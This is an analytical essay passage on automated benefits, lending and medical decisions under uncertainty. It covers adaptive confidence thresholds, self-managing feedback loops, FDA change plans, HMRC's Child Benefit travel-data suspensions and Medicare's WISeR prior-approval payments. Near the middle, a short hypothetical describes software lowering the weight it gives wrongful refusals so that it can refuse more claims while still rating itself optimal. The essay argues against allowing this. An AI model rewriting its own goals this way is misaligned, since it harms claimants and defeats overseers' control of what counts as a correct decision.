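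This works only for risks that somebody has thought of and can find examples of. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour that researchers have already specified. No earlier training method did better than the simple method of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those examples. For the rarest failures, the sampling could take millions of attempts.

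## Can a system safely adjust itself while in use?

An office that sets a confidence threshold on last year's claims assumes this year's will be similar. Suppose its software decides 700,000 claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Then the government changes the rules on part-time earnings, which affect one in ten of those claims. The software is as confident as before about the affected claims but now gets 20% of them wrong. Its total errors rise from 7,000 to 20,300 a year, while its coverage stays at 70%, so a manager who watched only the number of referrals would not notice the increase.

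Letting the software adjust itself as results come in may fix problems, but the office is then using a system it hasn't tested, and a bad adjustment affects every later claim. The risk depends on what the software may change. Moving a threshold changes only who decides a claim. Retraining the model can change the answer to any claim, and changing the goal changes what counts as a right answer.

### The loop, step by step

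The loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing comes from two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They feared that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to configure by hand, and proposed software that manages itself according to goals set by people. If the housing office used the loop to adjust when its software abstains, it might work as follows:

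1. **Monitor.** Each month, caseworkers decide again a random 1,000 of the claims that the software decided, without seeing its answers. They usually find about ten errors, but this month they find 29.
2. **Analyse.** The office's limit is 1.5%, or 15 errors in 1,000. If the true rate were at that limit, 29 or more errors would turn up less than once in 1,000 months, so the rise is probably real. Twenty of the 29 claims involve part-time earnings.
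3. **Plan.** The software compares possible responses on recently checked claims. Raising the threshold for everyone would add 200,000 referrals a year. Deferring only claims with part-time earnings would add 70,000 and bring the error rate on the rest back to 1%.
4. **Execute.** The software starts deferring those claims and stores the old settings in case it has to restore them.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the office monitored only successful appeals, it would miss errors nobody contested. If it tested 50 kinds of claim every month and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, it would get about 30 false alarms a year, and each could change how the software handled thousands of claims.

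Kephart and Chess gave the example of an accounting system that installs five new modules. Within minutes, tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version while it looks for the cause. This works because software can quickly check an invoice total, but a benefits office may wait months to learn that a refusal was wrong. When realistic tests are impossible, Kephart and Chess suggested running a new component alongside a trusted one. The office could run a new threshold alongside the current one for a month and compare their decisions before using the new one.

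They also warned that systems that adapt to one another may never settle, even when nothing outside them changes. Suppose the systems for two benefits share a review team that can take 1,000 cases a week and currently receives 800. Each system detects 200 free places and sends 200 more cases, so the team is 200 over its limit. Each then cuts 200, which takes the total back to 800, and the cycle starts again.

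### A threshold that follows the errors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a much simpler rule, which needs no explanation of why the cases have changed. It builds on split conformal prediction, and the housing office's software would again decide a claim only when its set of possible answers contained just one. After each case, the rule changes the setting that controls the size of the sets:

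a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − err(t))

Here a is the share of sets that the office will allow to miss the right answer, say 10%, and a(t) is the setting for case t. A lower setting produces larger sets, and so usually more referrals. The value of err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The step size, g, controls how fast the setting moves, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. Five claims might go like this:

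| Claim | Setting | Right answer in the set? | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Yes | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | Yes | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | No | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | No | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | Yes | 0.0925 |

Each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which keeps misses at about one in ten.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, the share of misses differs from a by no more than

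(the larger of a(1) and 1 − a(1), plus g) / (g × T).

With the office's numbers, this is 181/T. After 1,000 claims the share of misses could still be 18 percentage points too high, but after a million it must be within 0.02 points of 10%. The result holds however the claims change. The sets include every answer and cannot miss if the setting falls below zero, and they are empty and always miss if it rises above one. The setting therefore stays roughly between zero and one, which is possible only if the share of misses approaches 10% in the long run.

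The rule also worked on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would vary from day to day, with a target of 90% conformal coverage. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they highlighted four on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule did well on all 12. They also predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 American counties in 2020, ordering the counties from east to west to imitate the order in which results arrive on election night. With a fixed setting, conformal coverage dropped sharply whenever the results moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive rule stayed close to 90%.

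### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of cases. A system that listed every possible answer for nine of every ten claims and none for the tenth would meet a 10% error target exactly, but it would be useless.

The misses can also fall mostly on one group. If 90% of claimants are employees and the rest are self-employed, the office can meet its 10% target with sets that miss the right answer for 5% of employees and 55% of the self-employed. The office could run the rule separately for each group, but the guarantee would then take a long time to protect small groups. If 1,000 claims a year involve foreign pensions, the sets could miss the right answer for 28% of them in the first year and still meet the guarantee.

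Misses can also cluster in time. Any period can contain up to about 200 more misses than the target allows if the step size is 0.005, or up to about 10,000 more if it is 0.0001. A larger step limits such clusters but makes the setting less stable, so the sets may swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès found no automatic way to choose the step size and left the question open.

They also left open what to do when outcomes arrive late or in batches, which is a serious gap for a benefits office. If appeals take six months, the software will decide or defer 500,000 claims before the first result arrives. The correction may then be too large. If 1,000 results arrive together and 20% of them are misses, applying the rule to each one would lower the setting by a total of 0.5, from a starting value of 0.1 to −0.4, and every new claim would go to a caseworker.

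Moving a threshold doesn't fix a poor confidence score either, as Doku's film ratings showed. When Gibbs and Candès used a cruder score for share prices, conformal coverage swung much further from 90%.

### Mistakes that leave no evidence

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records.

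Suppose a bank lends only to groups that it expects to repay at least 90% of their loans. Market traders as a group repay 95%, but two of the first ten default, so the model estimates 80% and the bank stops lending to traders. Retraining the model every year doesn't change the estimate, because there are no new loans to traders. About 9% of groups with a true repayment rate of 95% would have at least two defaults in their first ten loans. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if a risky group repays its first ten loans, the bank keeps lending and soon learns about the defaults.

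Benefits offices have a similar problem with refusals. Suppose an office uses a rule like Gibbs and Candès's to keep wrongful refusals at 5% of all refusals. The true rate is 20%, but only one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals successfully. The office therefore records an error rate of 2%, and the rule makes the software refuse people more readily. If the share who appeal successfully stays the same, this continues until half of all refusals are wrong. The recorded rate would then be 5%, so the long-run guarantee would still hold for the errors the office records.

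Random audits can break this cycle. If the software refuses 200,000 claims a year, caseworkers can check a random 1% of them, or 2,000, in about 670 hours. If 5% of refusals are wrong, they will find about 100 errors and can estimate the true error rate at roughly 4–6%. Audits also produce results within days instead of months. But with only 2,000 results a year, Gibbs and Candès's guarantee is weak, since the error rate could still be nine percentage points above the target after a year.

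The audit also raises an ethical problem, because it corrects the decisions for about 100 families but leaves about 9,900 others wrongly refused. An office that finds a pattern in the errors should therefore reopen similar claims outside the sample.

An audit of the file can show whether someone qualified last month, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. To find out, the bank has to lend to some people it would normally refuse, which is called exploration. If it makes 1,000 such loans of £2,000 and 20% of the borrowers repay nothing, it loses £400,000 and leaves 200 people with debts they cannot pay. The other 800 get loans they would otherwise have been refused, and the bank may learn that it can safely lend to many more people like them.

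Exploration is much harder to justify when it means withholding help. An office should not refuse rent support to randomly chosen families to see who loses their home. It could instead grant some doubtful claims at random and promise not to ask for the money back. This would still treat identical claims differently, so the office would need a good reason and probably legal authority.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

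RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, aims to help robots adapt to situations their designers did not foresee. In *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues propose adding a step called Legitimate between planning and execution, in which the system tests a planned change in simulation, and sometimes on the robot itself, to see whether it still meets the safety and performance requirements.

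One case in the proposal is the *Gunnerus*, a Norwegian research ship. It got new thrusters in 2015 and became five metres longer in 2018, so the model that accurately described the original ship's motion no longer fits. Under the proposal, a monitor would detect when the model's predictions had become poor and start recording new data. The system would then look for the main cause of the errors and train an updated model. It would use the updated model only if tests showed better predictions. Otherwise, it would return to planning.

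A separate trustworthiness checker would sit between this loop and the ship, because the assumptions behind the tests might be wrong. The checker would enforce basic safety rules. For example, the ship may have to zigzag to collect enough data, and the checker would allow this only when there is enough room around it. Larsen and colleagues put the word "guarantee" in quotation marks because faulty sensors could mislead the whole system.

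The housing office could test a new threshold on last year's claims, but those would not reveal a problem with a rule that took effect this year. A few hundred recent claims that caseworkers had already decided would make a better test. The office could also keep its daily limit on stopped payments as a separate check.

Larsen and colleagues were describing plans and had few results to report. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* described the project as still at an early stage. Later work has developed parts of the loop. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) uses simulated copies of robots to detect unfamiliar conditions and trigger planning, with two industrial robots as test cases. *UAMTERS* (2026) measures how well a set of tests can detect potential failures.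 This matters because the reliability of the Legitimate step depends on the quality of its tests. To judge the whole design, researchers would need to know how often it lets a harmful change through and how often it blocks a useful one.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical regulators have a more developed procedure for changing software in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a device together with a plan for its future changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

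Under the FDA's 2024 edition, a plan should contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from a new model of scanner, or adapting the software to a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The plan should also state whether the software will make any changes automatically, and the FDA suggests setting boundaries for automatic changes.

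The manufacturer has to fix the pass mark for each change in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a gradual decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed a detection rate one percentage point lower, ten updates could lower the rate by ten points without any of them failing.

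If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must resolve the failure or record it and leave the change out. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan, or one that does not follow the agreed method, will probably need a new application. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also state what would trigger retraining, how they will monitor the device in use and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

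One of its hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model and release the new version if it raises fewer false alarms and still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

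A housing office could write a similar plan for its threshold. The software might be allowed to move the threshold between 90% and 97%, by no more than one point a month, after a test on recent claims. If a monthly audit found errors in more than 3% of its decisions, the software would return to the last approved setting and caseworkers would investigate. The plan should also set a limit for each main group.

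The FDA's guidance shows what a regulator will accept, but it doesn't include evidence that such plans prevent harm. Rules for newer software are also unsettled. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Other regulators are also interested in change control plans, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports on new international guidance that aims to align countries' rules more closely.

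### How much freedom the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for automatic changes to a threshold. Gibbs and Candès support these with a proof and good results on two kinds of real data, though feedback was quick and complete in both cases. A benefits office could reasonably allow small automatic changes if it used random audits and fixed limits. It might let the software send more claims to caseworkers automatically, but require a person's approval before the software decided more claims itself. The increase in referrals would also need a limit, because it could overwhelm the caseworkers.

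Retrained software needs to be tested before every release. Retraining can fix a poor ranking, which a new threshold cannot, but it can also introduce errors on claims the old model handled well. Repeated retraining can make results steadily worse, as with the shrinking debt advice service. Of the existing procedures for retraining, the FDA's is the best one for an office to follow, although the office would have to solve the selective labels problem first.

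None of this evidence supports letting a system alter its own goal. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify" the consequences of mistakes in the goals people set. They also thought such mistakes would be very hard to trace. A system that could rewrite its goals would be another source of mistakes in them.

In the earlier example of Chow's rule, a wrong refusal counted as ten and the software needed 99% confidence to refuse a claim. If the software could lower that weight to five, it could refuse claims at 98% confidence, and a claimant could face twice the risk of a wrongful refusal. The software's decisions would still be rated the best possible in any test that used the new weight.

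## What should happen when the system is unsure, and who decides?

The housing office's software treated a wrongful refusal as ten times as bad as a wrong payment because somebody chose that number. Somebody also has to decide what claimants receive while they wait for a decision, and that may affect them more than the confidence threshold does.

When the system abstains, some fallback still takes effect. If it abstains on 100,000 claims and caseworkers take four weeks to reach each one, those families spend the four weeks either with last month's payment or without it. A family that gets nothing is no better off during that time than one the office has refused. The usual defence is that the office can pay arrears later, but arrears don't reverse an eviction or refund an overdraft charge. If the office continues the payments instead, some of the families won't qualify, and it will either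 lose the money or demand it back after they have spent it. A first-time claimant has no earlier payment to continue, so the office must choose between making a provisional payment and making the claimant wait.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, made this choice for nearly 24,000 families. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. After a successful claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a move abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC had the Home Office compare a list of claimants with airline passenger records to find such cases. This data matching used no learned model. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software,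 decided to open each enquiry and suspend each payment.

The Home Office flagged claimants whose travel records suggested they had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that these records could not prove where somebody lived. They included people who had cancelled their trips, and they missed the return journey of anyone who flew out and came back by ferry.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records before contacting anyone. If a claimant seemed to have kept a job in Britain, HMRC continued the payments. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, and found 61% of them ineligible. HMRC took this high proportion as support for suspending payments immediately.

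HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout too, but they weren't available in time. It judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, and moved the check to the end of the process. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments in each case before the claimant could answer. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

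By mid-October, phone calls and press reports had made it clear that many of these families qualified. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It ran a simpler payroll check on the cases already open, which restored 5,327 payments, and let other claimants confirm by phone that they qualified.

To compare the pilot and the rollout fairly, the National Audit Office counted the cases that the payroll check removed in both. On that basis, HMRC confirmed 38% of rollout cases as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in a letter that by July 2026 the rollout figure was 39%, or about 9,300 families, while 14,400 had turned out to qualify (Marks, 2026).

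HMRC says the gap arose mainly because it accepted confirmation by phone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. If the pilot's rate was correct, about 12,800 families in the rollout were ineligible, and HMRC wrongly cleared roughly 3,500 of them. But the pilot's rate could be too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have qualified. The rollout also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. This made the rollout more likely to flag families for an absence before their child was born. Neither percentage is an independent measure of how many families were entitled to the money.

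HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year.

### Suspending first or paying while asking

Very little of that £60 million depended on stopping payments immediately. In 2026 Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child, so a family of average size gets about £158 every four weeks. If the flagged families were typical, paying the 9,300 ineligible ones for four more weeks would have cost about £1.5 million, even if HMRC recovered none of it. In that time, suspension withheld about £2.3 million from the 14,400 families who qualified. Many of them waited much longer, and Marks's figures imply that about 1,600 still had no confirmation at the end of December.

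However, paying while asking is sometimes the worse default, because the money lost on families who don't qualify can outweigh the harm of suspending payments to those who do. Suppose an office flags 100 families, 60 of whom qualify, and takes four weeks to check them. It counts the harm to a qualifying family of missing £158 as equal to losing £100 of public money, since the family will get the £158 back later. It expects to recover half of any money it pays wrongly. The first row of the table shows the cost of each default on these assumptions, and each other row changes one assumption.

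| Families who qualify | Harm of a missed payment | Wrong payments recovered | Cost of suspending first | Cost of paying while asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £100 | Half | £6,000 | £3,160 |
| 10 | £100 | Half | £1,000 | £7,110 |
| 60 | £20 | Half | £1,200 | £3,160 |
| 60 | £100 | None | £6,000 | £6,320 |

Paying is cheaper in the first row, but changing any one of the three assumptions makes suspending cheaper. In general, paying while asking is better when

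share who qualify × harm > share who do not × payment × share not recovered.

HMRC's results can be put into this formula. Assume that it could recover nothing, which is as favourable to suspension as possible. After the pilot's checks, suspending was the cheaper default as long as four missed weeks counted as less than £251 of harm. In the rollout, that limit fell to £102. Among the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland it was only £17, because 90% of them qualified. (Many people there fly out from Northern Ireland and return by road through Ireland, so the airline records make them look as if they never came back.)

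In the rollout, HMRC kept the default of suspending first but removed the check that had helped to justify it. Suspending first could therefore have been reasonable in the pilot and wrong in the rollout, even if people considered a missed payment equally serious in both.

The calculation leaves out one advantage of suspension, which is that people whose payments have stopped have a strong reason to reply. It also leaves out the harm of debt. A family that has moved abroad without realising it had to tell HMRC may owe years of payments, and another four weeks of payments would add to the debt.

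Harm is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, and HMRC made little attempt to do so. Before the rollout it expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden". Some families later told journalists how distressing it was to lose the income without warning. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 22p per eligible family, but this is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out everyone who didn't complain. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to restart, because it had mainly tracked ineligible claims and money saved.

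### Limits that loosen with evidence

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it began giving claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. Those who miss that deadline have another month before HMRC makes a final decision. Claimants still have a reason to answer, because their payments stop if they ignore the letters. HMRC also brought back the payroll check at the start of the process, shortened the forms and left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland.

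It also limited how many families a new mistake could affect. At first it opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each case. In the second half of April it raised the limit to 100 a week, and it planned further increases if the results were good.

Deciding when the results are good enough is hard because early results can be misleading. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, many more than 100 a week would have allowed, but had closed only about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, an improvement on 39%. However, HMRC usually takes longer to confirm that a claim is ineligible. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases it had closed by December were ineligible, and by February the figure was 41%. The final proportion for the new cases may therefore be well above half, but HMRC was already opening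 enquiries faster before it knew what that proportion would be.

An agency could instead set the stages of human review in advance. Suppose a regulator lets software prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

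These numbers are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. The short list matters more for rare mistakes because it limits the harm they can do. A benefits office that let software stop payments would need much more evidence before it moved to weekly samples. It should also delay the next stage if the results are bad, because the number of cases completed doesn't show how well they went.

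### Paying companies for refusals

Staged limits work only if the people running a system want to find its mistakes. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has been testing an arrangement that gives those people a financial reason not to look for them. Doctors in traditional Medicare have not needed advance approval for most treatments. Since January 2026, under a programme called WISeR, six technology companies, each covering one state, have used AI and other software to review requests for about a dozen treatments, including spinal injections. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

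The programme's rules on human review are stricter for refusals than for approvals, which is sensible. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a qualified clinician must review each case before a company refuses it. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) But the companies earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment at 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the treatment, less adjustments for savings that Medicare was already making and for the company's quality score. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of carrying out reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out. (GAO is the audit office of the US Congress.)

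If Medicare usually spends $4,000 on a treatment, a refusal that stands earns the company $1,000, ignoring the savings Medicare was already making. Records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS show that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. If the company wrongly refused ten requests and doctors got six of the refusals reversed, it would still earn at least $3,600 from the other four after this cut, before its own costs, compared with nothing for correctly approving all ten.

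CMS has a serious defence of the programme, which doesn't change what Medicare covers, so a company may refuse only treatments that fail the existing rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician in the relevant specialty. The company bears the cost of each resubmission, is paid at most once per patient for a given treatment, and loses the payment if its refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme.

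There is also waste to prevent. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Prior approval is one of the few tools insurers have to control how much care people use. It is less suited to this problem, because most of the increase came from higher prices, which CMS has cut separately.

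The early results are mixed. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals, so their review had a real effect. The reversals also mean that the first stage was wrong, or lacked the necessary documents, in a large share of the cases it did not approve. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the director of CMS's Innovation Center said some difference was to be expected at the start.

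Delay has been a more obvious problem. Companies are supposed to decide within three days, but EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six companies in the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes one letter about 459 New Jersey cases still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days. The company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, but doctors told CMS they had to postpone procedures for patients in pain.

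Innovaccer, the company that covers Ohio, chose a fallback that favoured patients. About a month before the launch, it warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Yet in March doctors in Ohio were still complaining that they had waited weeks for answers, and an automatic approval does little for a patient if the doctor never hears about it.

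WISeR also relaxes its review requirement for doctors and suppliers with good records. They can earn an exemption if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. Ten requests is a small sample. Someone whose requests deserved approval only 70% of the time would have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten approved, and the exemption lasts at least a year. The payments are also a problem, because a company gives up possible income from everyone it exempts.

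None of this proves that the companies refuse treatment for money. Unfinished software and a rushed start explain much of the delay, and EFF is campaigning against the programme's secrecy. The payment rule is still hard to justify, because it makes the audits and appeals work against the companies' interest. CMS could instead pay the same fee for every review, but the easiest way to earn a flat fee is to approve everything without reading it. CMS would therefore have to check a random sample of both approvals and refusals, and decide how much to charge the company for each kind of error.

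### Who may set the price of an error

Chow's rule can be applied only after someone has put a figure on how bad each outcome is. Those figures depend partly on facts. An agency can ask families what a missed payment cost them in bank charges and late rent, and it can measure how much wrongly paid money it recovers. But weighing £100 of hardship for an eligible family against £100 of public money is a political judgement that no survey can settle.

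In the Child Benefit exercise, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check, but none of them had clear authority to make that decision. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had been responsible for the whole exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did to the families it flagged.

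WISeR has clearer rules, but CMS introduced them without the scrutiny the law requires. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching the programme was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. Congress had a chance to object only after patients had lived with the programme for six months, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. Lawmakers may return to the programme soon, because the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

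The companies have the weakest case for deciding how much each kind of error should count, since they profit from one kind and patients bear the harm. The agency has a better case because it answers to elected politicians, but it also has savings targets to meet. The legislature is therefore the best place to settle the main choices, such as whether an agency may stop a payment before the person has had time to reply. Legislators can't set a figure for every kind of claim, so agencies would have to work out the details and consult the people whom mistakes would harm. HMRC consulted outside groups on its letters to claimants for the second rollout, but had not involved even its own customer specialists in the first.

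This would not guarantee that harms are weighed fairly. Elected governments also want savings, as Robodebt showed, and a parliament can knowingly accept harm to people with little political influence. The best protection is probably to publish the figures, including the harm the agency assumes and the share of flagged people it expects to qualify. Claimants could then use their rights of contest to challenge the default itself as well as its effect on their own case. Publication would also help the agency's staff. If HMRC had published the figures behind its decision to suspend first, the people at the May workshop would have had to work them out again before they dropped the payroll check.
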